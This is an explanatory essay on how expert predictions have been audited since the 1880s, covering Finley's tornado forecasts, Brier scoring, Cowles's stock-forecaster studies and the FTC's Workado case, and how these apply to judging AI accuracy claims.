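# Early tests of expert prediction and what they teach about judging AI capability claims

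## What does it mean to audit an expert's predictions?

Auditing an expert's predictions means scoring a complete record of them against what happened. Many fields rely on expert predictions. Investors buy market forecasts, parole boards want to know which prisoners will offend again, doctors and psychologists judge how a patient will fare, and governments employ analysts to estimate the chance of a war. Since the 1880s, a small number of scientists, economists and psychologists have audited such predictions to find out whether the experts can predict.

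Most forecasters' predictions are never audited. Roger Babson, who began selling business statistics to American investors in 1904, is a good example. The business historian Walter Friedman, writing in Financial History (2026), estimates that Babson had around 15,000 subscribers in 1930, each paying $100 to $200 a year. Babson had warned of a stock market collapse since the mid-1920s, and on September 5, 1929 he told a conference, "Sooner or later a crash is coming, and it may be terrific." Prices fell at once but soon recovered. The October crash then made Babson a celebrity. He later predicted the end of the Depression too early, promising that 1931 would bring the best opportunities in a generation, but his subscriber base still grew. Babson College, which he founded, still credits him on its biographical page, *Roger Babson*, as the first financial forecaster to predict the 1929 crash,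 though it concedes that his chart of economic indicators proved imperfect.

Babson may well have understood the excesses of the 1920s better than his rivals did, but his famous prediction of the 1929 crash is weak evidence of it, because a warning repeated for years without a date will look good after any crash. The Dow Jones index of industrial shares more than doubled between 1926 and September 1929. At its lowest point that November it was still above its 1926 level, though it had fallen far lower by 1932. Whether a subscriber gained from the advice therefore depends on when he sold and when he bought back. To find out, someone would have to list every warning and all-clear with its date, note what the market did next, and compare the result with that of an investor who ignored Babson.

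### What the auditor adds

The auditor's first job is to get the predictions in writing before anyone knows the outcome, because people misremember what they predicted. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) reported an experiment on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people gave probabilities for outcomes such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, in an unannounced memory test, they tried to recall their own numbers. People who had thought the meeting unlikely later remembered having thought it likely, according to Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reports that after three to six months, 84 percent of the subjects remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. So an expert who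 sincerely claims to have predicted an event may be wrong about that.

The record also has to be complete, including the misses, the forecasts that nothing would happen and the forecasts everyone has forgotten. Who picks the questions matters too, because forecasters who choose their own can stick to easy ones. Forecasters who speak only when confident leave no record of the hard cases.

Vague wording also makes predictions hard to audit. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring political forecasts, and his colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The CIA had the same problem in March 1951, when its Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the historian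 who helped run the office, took the phrase to mean about 65%. When he asked the members of the board behind the estimate, they gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018). Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for consistent use of a few agreed odds expressions.

Vague words also make excuses easier. Tetlock and colleagues describe how a forecaster in trouble can reply that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. A number and a deadline rule out most of these excuses. According to The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), researchers who entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had to answer questions such as whether the Nikkei share index would close above 9,500. Both sides can agree on the answer to a question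 like that.

Finally, the auditor needs a baseline, a simple method of prediction that the forecaster must beat. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, lists the usual ones for weather: random chance, the assumption that conditions will stay as they are, and the long-run average for the place and season. The long-run average is a base rate, which is how often an event happens in the relevant class of cases. If it rains on 30% of April days in a town, someone who knows no meteorology can say "30%" every morning in April and do fairly well. The site also distinguishes a forecast's quality (its agreement with events) from its value (whether it helps anybody make a decision). Its example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but has little value because anyone can make it. Most audits measure quality, so an expert with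 a mediocre score may still be useful to clients. An airport, for instance, may reasonably prefer a forecaster who warns of fog too often.

### The audits, 1884 to 2015

- 1884: John P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts, and three other writers re-examined them within six months, a dispute that Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs.
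- 1928: Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, used the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois to build a points table for predicting who would break parole.
- 1933 and 1944: Alfred Cowles, who had closed his own forecasting service after the 1929 crash, scored the stock picks and market forecasts of 45 professional agencies, the subject of Cowles (1932), in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, and later followed some of the forecasters for longer.
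- 1954: Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed studies that compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas.
- 1984 to 2003: Tetlock collected probability judgements about political and economic events from 284 experts and scored them against what happened.
- 2011 to 2015: IARPA ran its tournament, in which five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, under a programme that IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page describes.

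### Scoring a probability

A yes/no prediction is right or wrong. A forecast of 70% is neither, since an event with a 70% chance will fail to happen three times in ten. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to score such forecasts, and auditors still use it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

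BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given for event i and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Brier worried that forecasters who knew how their office would grade them could issue whatever forecast suited the grading formula instead of their real opinion. Scoring forecasts by squared error removes that incentive. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but announces q. Her expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by announcing what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and the forecasting specialist Kolassa describes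 the Brier score as a very common example.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried the method on ten actual rain forecasts. His scores are twice what they would be on the modern yes/no scale because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain". The forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale). It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21). But nobody could have known in advance that it would rain exactly three times, so Brier also calculated the score for someone who assumed a climate average of 20%, which was 0.44 (0.22). An auditor who computes the base rate from the outcomes under test gives the baseline a slight advantage that no real forecaster would have.

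Readers need a baseline to interpret any Brier score. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always predicts 2% will score about 0.02, which looks excellent but takes no skill. Scores from different sets of questions therefore can't be compared without their baselines.

### A worked example

Two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, give probabilities for the same five events.

| Event | Happened? | Anna | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
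|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing party wins the election | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Oil ends the year above $100 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Central bank cuts rates by June | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Two states sign a peace treaty by June | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Finance minister resigns this year | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.33** | | **0.226** |

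Anna and Ben each leaned the right way on three of the five events, so counting hits doesn't distinguish them, but the Brier score does. Anna's 0.33 is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% every time, while Ben's 0.226 is somewhat better. Ben's score is also slightly better than the 0.24 he would have got by always saying 40%, the base rate (two of the five events happened).

Anna's forecasts are poorly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities do not match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 90%, the event happens about nine times in ten. Anna said 90% four times, and the event happened twice. But she is better than Ben at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. She gave an average probability of 90% to the events that happened and 63% to the others, a gap of 27 points.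 Ben's averages were 65% and 53%, a gap of 12 points.

Real forecasters can also sort cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained after 7% of those that put the chance below 20%, and after half of those that put it at 80% or more. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones reasonably well, but the high probabilities were much too high. Such a forecaster is still useful because someone else can correct the probabilities. If an auditor changed each of Anna's 90% forecasts to 50%, her score would fall to 0.202 and she would beat Ben.

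That correction is suspect, though, because the auditor chose it after seeing the outcomes. The remedy is cross-validation, which means testing a rule on cases that nobody used to build it. The auditor would work out the correction from one batch of Anna's forecasts, then apply it unchanged to a new batch. This matters even more for formulas, such as a parole table or an equation that combines test results, because a formula with many adjustable weights will fit chance patterns in its sample. An equation with as many weights as there are cases can usually reproduce every outcome in the data even when its inputs are random numbers, but it will then be useless on new cases.

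Five events are also far too few to rank forecasters reliably. If the two states had signed their treaty, Anna would have scored 0.17 and Ben 0.186, and their ranking would have reversed. The IARPA tournament used more than 200 questions, and Tetlock's experts made about 29,000 predictions.

### Claims about AI

An AI capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a task at a given level. For example, a company might announce that its program identifies skin cancer from photographs with 95% accuracy, as well as a dermatologist does. This is a claim of expertise like Babson's, and a buyer can ask the auditor's questions about it.

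Auditing an accuracy figure requires knowing what it is being compared with. If 95 of every 100 photographs show harmless moles, a program that labels every photograph "harmless" is 95% accurate and never finds a cancer. A comparison with dermatologists depends on which dermatologists took the test, how long they had for each picture, and whether they could examine the patient as they normally would.

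An audit of a program that detects disease in photographs should check which cases were used to test it. Photographs from one clinic's archive may be sharper, or show more advanced disease, than those the program will be used on elsewhere. Engineers may also have used some of them to train the program, in which case the test has the same defect as a parole table that its makers check only against the prisoners they used to build it.

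It also matters who chose the test cases. A company that runs its program on ten collections of photographs and publishes the best result has made a selection much like the one that made Babson famous. An auditor of software has an advantage over an auditor of people here, because the program can take the whole test again under someone else's supervision, on photographs its makers have never seen, whereas Babson cannot go back to 1925 and make his forecasts again.

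## How could tornado forecasts be 96.6% correct and show little skill?

In 1882 the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, put Sergeant John P. Finley in charge of investigating tornadoes and developing ways to forecast them, according to Geelhart, in *John P. Finley's Rules for Tornado Forecasting*. For a trial in 1884, Finley divided the country east of the Rocky Mountains into 18 districts. Twice a day from March to May, he studied the latest weather map and stated whether conditions in each district were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes. Most forecasts covered the next eight hours. He counted "favorable" as correct if at least one funnel cloud appeared inside the district in that time, and "unfavorable" as correct if none did. In the results he published that July, the share of correct forecasts was generally above 95%.

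Finley gave his results by month and district. Murphy pools them into one table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. His accuracy, meaning the share of all forecasts that were correct, was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

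### The forecaster who always says no

Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied in the same journal two months later. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) notes that a letter in *Science* that August, signed only "G.", had already remarked that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could average 95% this way.

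Tornadoes occurred on only 1.8% of the occasions, so nearly all of Finley's accuracy came from forecasting "no tornado" for districts where one was very unlikely. His 100 tornado warnings lowered his accuracy. If he had forecast "no tornado" on those occasions too, he would have been right 72 times instead of 28.

Finley could even have raised his accuracy by discarding about half of his tornado warnings at random, as Stephenson (2000) shows in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*. He would have had 14 hits instead of 28, and 37 false alarms instead of 72. He would have missed 37 of the 51 tornadoes, yet his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%.

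### Correcting for chance

Gilbert first tried leaving out the 2,680 easy successes, when Finley correctly forecast no tornado. That leaves the 123 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both. Finley was right on 28 of them, a ratio of 0.228.

But even a forecaster who issued warnings at random would get a few right, so Gilbert estimated how many. Finley issued 100 warnings, and tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions. If he had scattered the warnings blindly, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.82 hits. Gilbert removed these lucky hits from both halves of the ratio:

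(28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) = 26.18 / 121.18 = 0.216

A perfect forecaster scores 1 on this measure, a random one averages about 0, and one who does worse than chance scores below 0.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher and logician, published another solution in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction i of the forecasts, and that someone who knew nothing had made the rest at random. The fraction i then measures the skill in the whole set. To find it, suppose the ignorant forecaster says "tornado" with probability r. When a tornado is coming, the infallible forecaster always warns and the ignorant one warns with probability r, so the share of tornadoes forecast is i + (1 − i)r. When no tornado is coming, only the ignorant forecaster ever warns, so the share of quiet occasions with a warning is (1 − i)r. Subtracting the second share from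 the first leaves i. In Finley's case:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's record is what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52.3% of the forecasts and another forecaster had made the rest by guessing at random, saying "tornado" about one time in eighteen.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a third measure that December. He multiplied Peirce's figure by a similar one that groups cases by forecast instead of by outcome. A tornado followed 28 of Finley's 100 warnings and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, so the second figure is 0.280 − 0.009 = 0.271. The product is 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142.

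### Why the figures differ

Two altered versions of Finley's record show more clearly how the measures differ. The middle column below uses Stephenson's coin-toss version. The last column keeps Finley's 28 hits but doubles his false alarms from 72 to 144.

| Measure | Finley's record | About half the warnings dropped at random | Twice as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.940 |
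| Gilbert | 0.216 | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.497 |
| Doolittle | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.077 |

Accuracy counts every correct forecast equally, so a forecaster can score well by rarely warning of tornadoes. Gilbert's ratio gives almost no weight to easy, correct forecasts of no tornado, and it falls sharply when false alarms increase. Peirce's measure mostly reflects the share of tornadoes the forecaster predicted, and 72 extra false alarms hardly change it because there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Doolittle's score is low unless most tornadoes had a warning and most warnings were right.

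All of these except plain accuracy correct for chance. Modern forecasters usually do this with a skill score, which measures how far a forecaster improves on a stated baseline. A common form is (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline). The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Finley made 2,708 correct forecasts, and a random forecaster with his number of warnings would have made about 2,656, which gives him a skill score of 0.355. A forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have made 2,752, and against that baseline Finley's skill score is −0.86. Doolittle calculated the 0.355 in 1888 but did not think it had any scientific value, since it still averaged easy forecasts with hard ones. Meteorologists now use this measure widely and name it after Paul Heidke, who published it in 1926.

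The philosophers Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's measure is the only adequate one for rare and dangerous events. Forecasters try to match their forecasts to the weather, so they should be judged by the share of tornadoes and the share of quiet periods they forecast correctly. When the event is rare, a miss also lowers the score more than a false alarm does. In Finley's table, a miss lowers it by 1/51 of a point and a false alarm by 1/2,752, so one miss counts as much as about 54 false alarms.

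That ratio of 54 is also a weakness, because it depends only on how rare tornadoes were, not on the harm done by a miss or a false alarm. Ebert and Milne accept that the same property would be a drawback for dangerous events that are common. Doolittle had a related complaint, that Peirce's method gave little weight to whether the warnings came true, which matters a great deal to a farmer deciding whether to take his family to the cellar.

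### What Finley could do

Finley's forecasts did contain information about tornadoes. He forecast 28 of the 51 observed tornadoes, about 15 times as many as random warnings would have caught. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his other forecasts, so a district was about 33 times as likely to have one after a warning. Stephenson concludes that the forecasts had some real skill. In the passage that Halbert (2021, *Library Series*) transcribes, Gilbert said they showed "encouraging progress" and asked readers not to think that he undervalued the work.

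A warning that is right 28% of the time can also be worth having. In 1890 Nichols, another participant in the debate, pointed out that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast might justify a tornado warning, because the stakes are much higher. Finley's 100 warnings may therefore have been reasonable, even though they lowered his accuracy.

The observations were also incomplete. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations but said they were too few to cover the districts, so some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. The meteorologist Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, objected that a tornado five miles over a district's border counted against Finley twice, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. He rescored the forecasts for June 1885, which had 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses. Gilbert's ratio without the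 correction for chance gave 15%. Hazen gave partial credit for near misses and for other destructive storms, and got 49%. His complaint about borders was fair, but he set the partial credits after the storms had happened, and Finley had asked him and several others to take up the question, so the 49% is weak evidence of skill.

Finley's forecasts were clearly better than random ones, but his results don't show how much his daily study of the weather map added. Gilbert and Peirce compared him with someone who scatters warnings evenly over all districts and days. Tornadoes are much more common in the Mississippi valley than east of the Alleghenies, so someone who knew only that, and put all the warnings where tornadoes are common, would also beat chance. Finley had compiled tornado records himself, and Halbert suspects that a forecast based on such records alone would have done about as well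 as Finley's or slightly better, though he found no figures to test this.

### The same problem with a modern detector

Anyone who uses a detector for something rare can make the mistake that Gilbert found. Suppose a hospital uses a program to check chest X-rays for a disease that 2% of its patients have. The program catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the program flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 healthy patients, so 180 of its 670 alarms are right, or about 27%.

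The program is 94.9% accurate, while one that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The program is still useful, because a flagged patient's chance of having the disease rises from 2% to 27%, and an unflagged patient's falls to 0.2%. A doctor should treat a flag as a reason for another test, not as a 94.9% chance that the patient is ill.

Now suppose the makers tested the same program on X-rays in which half the patients had the disease. About 95% of its alarms would be right, even though its error rates had not changed. A buyer who saw only this test would expect a far larger share of the alarms to be right than the hospital will find.

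### The Workado case

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, announced a settlement with Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised that the tool could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written something, and that it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Two students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly online. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The company also promised that the tool would recognize text from other AI systems, such as Claude and GPT-4, which the students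 had not used in training.

The students, Sivesind and Winje, had been open about this. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, they reported that the model was right 98.2% of the time on abstracts like those in its training data, and they labeled the result "in-domain". They also published tests on other kinds of text. According to the FTC, the model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written part. Workado used the figure for academic text in its advertisements.

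The FTC's press release called the 53% an accuracy rate on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is too harsh for the test as a whole, because 53.2% is only the share of AI-written text that the model caught, like Finley's 28 tornadoes out of 51. A coin would also flag half of the human writing. If the mix was half human and half AI, and both figures come from the same test, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human text. Its score on Peirce's measure would be about 0.49, close to Finley's 0.52. The complaint makes the coin comparison more carefully, applying it to customers who had written their copy with AI and wanted to know whether a detector would notice. For them, 53.2% is the right figure.

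Even the academic result would mislead some users. The students' figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 3% of the human abstracts. If a journal used the model and 2% of its submissions were AI-written, only about 38% of the flagged submissions would be AI-written.

After public comment, the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of any AI-detection product unless it has competent and reliable evidence for the claim at the time. It must also keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC on its compliance.

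## Did stock market forecasters beat chance?

Alfred Cowles built an investment firm in Colorado Springs that sold a stock market newsletter. According to Edwards, in *Eighty-one years later*, Cowles began collecting other people's advice in July 1927, recording the shares that large institutions bought and the tips in the financial press. He was therefore already keeping records when the market crashed in October 1929. Most forecasters had been too optimistic, and according to Kapuria-Foreman, in *The Cowles Commission*, their failure led him to stop forecasting. He closed the newsletter in 1931, telling subscribers that he did not know enough to predict the market.

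Cowles hoped to find a forecaster who beat chance. In a passage quoted by the finance blog The Irrelevant Investor, he reasoned that if some person or firm could predict prices, their success might reveal which economic theories or statistical methods were sound. He presented his results on December 31, 1932, and published them the following July in *Econometrica*, a new journal that he funded.

### The 1933 audit

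Cowles audited four kinds of forecaster. Two kinds chose individual shares, and the other two predicted whether the whole market would rise or fall.

| Forecasters | What they did | Period | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 financial services | Made about 7,500 recommendations of individual shares | January 1928 to July 1932 | The average share | 1.43% a year worse |
| 20 fire insurance companies | Bought shares for themselves | 1928 to 1931 | The average share | 1.20% a year worse |
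| 24 financial publications | Forecast the whole market | January 1928 to June 1932 | The average of random forecasts | 4% a year worse |
| W. P. Hamilton, editor of the Wall Street Journal | Forecast the whole market | 1904 to 1929 | Holding the shares in the Dow Jones index | 12% a year, against 15.5% |

The first three results come from Cowles's own summary, reproduced in Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*. The blog elsewhere lists 25 publications, perhaps counting the Wall Street Journal, but Cowles wrote 24 both in that summary and in 1944. The first three groups total 60, more than the 45 agencies Cowles said he had studied, so some firms presumably both picked shares and forecast the market.

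Shares picked at random will, on average, do as well as the average share. The services and the insurers both did slightly worse. Some individual firms did better, but when Cowles tested the best records, he judged that luck was the more probable explanation. The insurers' choices are interesting because they were staking their own money, and a purchase is much less ambiguous than a hint in a newsletter. But an insurer must be able to pay claims after a large fire, so it may choose shares for reasons other than their expected return.

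Hamilton was the best-known forecaster in the study. He followed the Dow Theory, a set of rules for reading the market's direction from its recent highs and lows. Cowles went through 255 of his editorials and found 90 forecasts of a change in the market, of which 45 were right and 45 wrong. A forecaster who is right half the time can still make money if he catches the large moves, but over 26 years a dollar invested on Hamilton's advice would have grown to about $19, and a dollar left in the index to about $42. *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* (Dimand and Veloce, 2010) reports that later economists reversed the verdict on him by taking risk into account.

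### Drawing cards

Gilbert could calculate Finley's lucky hits with one multiplication. Luck is harder to calculate for a market forecaster, because his result depends on when he changes his advice and how far prices move in between. Cowles therefore simulated it. For the 24 market forecasters, he compiled 24 imaginary records of random advice given at random intervals. Edwards describes how Cowles used playing cards to simulate random portfolios, more than a decade before physicists at Los Alamos made such simulations famous as the "Monte Carlo" method.

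Anyone can make a record of this sort with a pack of cards. One card decides how many weeks the next piece of advice will last, and another decides what it is, with red for shares and black for cash. Repeating the draws through four and a half years of actual prices shows how much money an imaginary investor would have at the end. The spread of results across 24 such investors measures how well or badly people can do by luck.

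Forecasters' scores can vary widely by chance alone. If 24 people each make 20 yes/no predictions by tossing a coin, each person has about a 6% chance of getting 14 or more right, but there is about a 76% chance that at least one of the 24 will.

Cowles found that the best real forecasters did no better than the best of his imaginary ones, but the worst real forecasters tended to lose more than the worst imaginary one. This is strange, because subscribers could profit from a reliably wrong forecaster by doing the opposite of what he advised.

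Optimism is a more likely explanation for the agencies' 4% shortfall than timing that was worse than chance. In 1931, when the market fell 54%, they made 16 bullish forecasts (predicting a rise) for every three bearish ones. An investor lost about 5% of his wealth that year for each extra tenth of his money he kept in shares. The random investors were in shares only about half the time, so an agency that leaned towards shares would have fallen behind them even if its timing was no worse than chance. Since the agencies mostly leaned the same way, much of the shortfall may reflect a single shared mistake in one very bad market.

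Cowles also had trouble deciding how many separate predictions each agency had made. An editor who writes "buy" every week for six months has made closer to one prediction than 26, so a long run of good weeks may come from a single lucky call. According to Kapuria-Foreman, Cowles assumed an average number of changes of advice per year and calculated correlations only for the two best and two worst records, which he worried was too few. On this test too, the best forecaster did only slightly better than chance and the worst did much worse.

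### Eleven forecasters over fifteen years

Four and a half years is a short time to judge a forecaster, especially when it includes the worst crash in American history. Cowles (1944), in *Stock Market Forecasting*, therefore followed 11 of the 24 publications for longer. He tracked seven for 15½ years, up to July 1943, and the other four for about 11 years.

Because the forecasts were often vague, Cowles had two readers independently grade how bullish or bearish each one was, and he averaged their grades. The average determined how much of an imaginary investor's money was in shares: all of it for a wholly bullish forecast, three-quarters for a half-bullish one, half for a doubtful one, a quarter for a half-bearish one and none for a wholly bearish one. If one reader graded an issue half-bullish and the other graded it doubtful, the investor had 62.5% of his money in shares that week. If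 an agency published nothing new, its last forecast stayed in force.

Cowles's baseline was an investor who always kept half his money in shares and half in cash. He called this the "random forecasting record" because it equals the average of all possible records, although he drew no cards to produce it. For example, suppose the market rises 20% in the first week and 25% in the second, and an investor is either fully in or fully out each week. A dollar becomes $1.50 if he is in for both weeks, $1.20 if he is in for only the first, $1.25 if only the second, and $1.00 if he stays out. The average is $1.2375. The half-invested investor gains 10% and then 12.5%, so he also ends with $1.2375 (1.10 × 1.125).

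The agency's score, which Cowles called the index of performance, is the value of its follower's money divided by the value of the half-invested investor's money, minus 1:

Index = [Π (1 + qₜrₜ) / Π (1 + ½rₜ)] − 1

Here rₜ is the market's change in week t, qₜ is the fraction of the money invested in shares under the forecast, and Π means multiplying the weekly figures together. A positive index means the forecaster beat the baseline.

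Cowles illustrated the method with an invented forecaster and six weekly prices: 50, 60, 75, 75, 60 and 54. The table starts both investors with $100. (Cowles rounded to two decimals at each step, so his figures differ slightly.)

| Price change | Market | Forecaster's money in shares | Forecaster's follower | Half-invested investor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | +20% | All | $120.00 | $110.00 | +9.1% |
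| 60 to 75 | +25% | None | $120.00 | $123.75 | −3.0% |
| 75 to 75 | 0% | Half | $120.00 | $123.75 | −3.0% |
| 75 to 60 | −20% | All | $96.00 | $111.38 | −13.8% |
| 60 to 54 | −10% | Half | $91.20 | $105.81 | −13.8% |

The forecaster gains on the baseline in the first week by being fully invested while the market rises. He loses that lead in the second week by staying out of a larger rise. Nothing changes in the third week because the market doesn't move. In the fourth week he is fully invested during a fall, which costs him most. In the last week he and the half-invested investor both lose money, and the index doesn't change.

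A forecaster can beat this baseline without making any judgement. Someone who advised buying every week would have finished the example with $108, about 2% ahead of the half-invested investor. Such advice beats the baseline whenever prices rise steadily and loses to it when they fall, much as a forecaster who always says "no tornado" does well in a quiet season. The scores also left out dividends, brokerage fees and interest on cash. Omitting dividends counted against bullish agencies, whose followers would have held more shares, and omitting fees favoured agencies that often changed their advice.

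### Results of the longer audit

Six of the 11 agencies beat the half-invested record and five fell short. On average, the 11 beat it by 0.2% a year. The best was ahead by 6.02% a year, enough over 15½ years to leave a follower with about two and a half times as much money as the half-invested investor. The worst was behind by 5.62% a year. Cowles discounted the best record because it was the best of 11, though he also found that the same agency had beaten the market over 40 years. He found no evidence in the 11 records of an ability to predict the market.

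The 11 may also have been better forecasters than the original 24 as a group. According to Novel Investor, over half of the 24 had shut down by the time of the second study. If the worst forecasters tended to close first, the average for the rest overstates how well all 24 forecast.

The 11 agencies made 6,904 forecasts, of which 4,712 were bullish, 1,107 doubtful and 1,085 bearish. Each agency made far more bullish forecasts than bearish ones. Yet the market was falling, by Cowles's definition, for 98 of the 186 months, and it ended the period at about two-thirds of its starting level.

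Cowles divided the period into 17 major swings, counting any rise of more than 33% or fall of more than 25%. The agencies as a group were right in every rising market and wrong in every falling one. A group that always advised buying would have had the same results, so being right in the rising markets is no evidence of skill.

The 11 agencies seem to have avoided some of the market's falls. The market ended a third lower between 1928 and 1943, so an agency that advised buying every week would have done more than 1% a year worse than an investor who kept half their money in shares. Despite their optimism, the 11 agencies roughly matched that investor. Their followers would still have done just as well, on average, by keeping half their money in shares without subscribing.

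### Why customers kept paying

Cowles suggested that readers prefer good news to bad, and that a cheerful forecaster therefore attracts the following he probably needs to stay in business for long. If he was right, the agencies were optimistic partly because they competed for subscribers, and those that lasted long enough for Cowles to audit them would tend to be the cheerful ones.

This is plausible, but Cowles didn't compare the subscriber numbers of optimistic and pessimistic agencies, and Babson became famous for predicting a crash. Cowles also offered an explanation more favorable to the forecasters. Between 1871 and 1927, American industrial shares had gained an average of 3.8% a year on top of dividends, and the longest wait for a new high had been under ten years, from 1889 to 1899. A forecaster who relied on that base rate would reasonably have expected the market to recover in the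 1930s, but that expectation failed for 15 years.

Subscribers may also have been less disappointed than the audit suggests. From 1928 to 1932, the 24 publications did 4% a year worse than random forecasts, but following random forecasts would have kept an investor partly in cash while prices collapsed. An investor who followed a typical publication almost certainly lost less than one who held shares throughout, and may have credited the advice.

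In *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, the marketing professor J. Scott Armstrong (1980) argued that however much evidence there is against seers, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers". He had reviewed studies of forecasting in finance, psychology and several other fields, including one from 1930 in which Garfield Cox found that experts had no advantage in forecasting share prices. Armstrong concluded that a little expertise helps people predict change but more adds almost nothing, and he advised clients to hire the cheapest expert.

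Armstrong's main explanation for why investors hire the best adviser available was that they want to avoid responsibility, since they can then blame the adviser for any losses. He supported this with a study which found that New York courts accepted psychiatrists' opinions in 87% of cases about whether mental patients were dangerous, although many studies had found that psychiatrists could not tell. The judges may have been passing on the responsibility, as Armstrong thought, but they may also have had nothing better to go on.

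Another of Armstrong's examples is closer to Cowles's idea about good news. Experts forecast how many beds six Michigan hospitals would need. The administrators had paid for this advice, but they were satisfied only when a forecast matched what they already believed, and otherwise they ignored it. Their own estimates were higher than the experts' for five of the six hospitals, and they ended up with 50% more beds than they needed. The experts' lower forecasts were evidently more accurate, so this case doesn't fit well with Armstrong's claim that experts have little to offer.

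Armstrong also thought that people are slow to learn from failed predictions because they look mainly for evidence that they are right. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "add two each time" and tested only sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The experimenter told them each time that the set obeyed the rule, because the rule was only that the numbers increased. About a quarter found it. An investor who buys on a newsletter's tip and sees the price rise can make the same error. To test the tip, he would have to check whether shares the newsletter ignored had also risen.

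None of Armstrong's studies surveyed investors about why they subscribed, so his account of their motives is a guess. Four of the 11 publications in Cowles's second study were financial periodicals, and people may have bought them for the news. Subscribers also could not easily have acted on the audit, because Cowles left out the names of the 11 in 1944, fearing disputes over how he had interpreted their forecasts. A subscriber who read his paper could not tell whether his own service was the best or the worst.

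## How can skill be told apart from luck and risk?

A forecaster can have a good record without skill, either by luck or by taking a risk that happened to turn out well. Cowles allowed for luck in his audits, but he did not allow for risk when he judged Hamilton, the Wall Street Journal editor.

### The best of eleven

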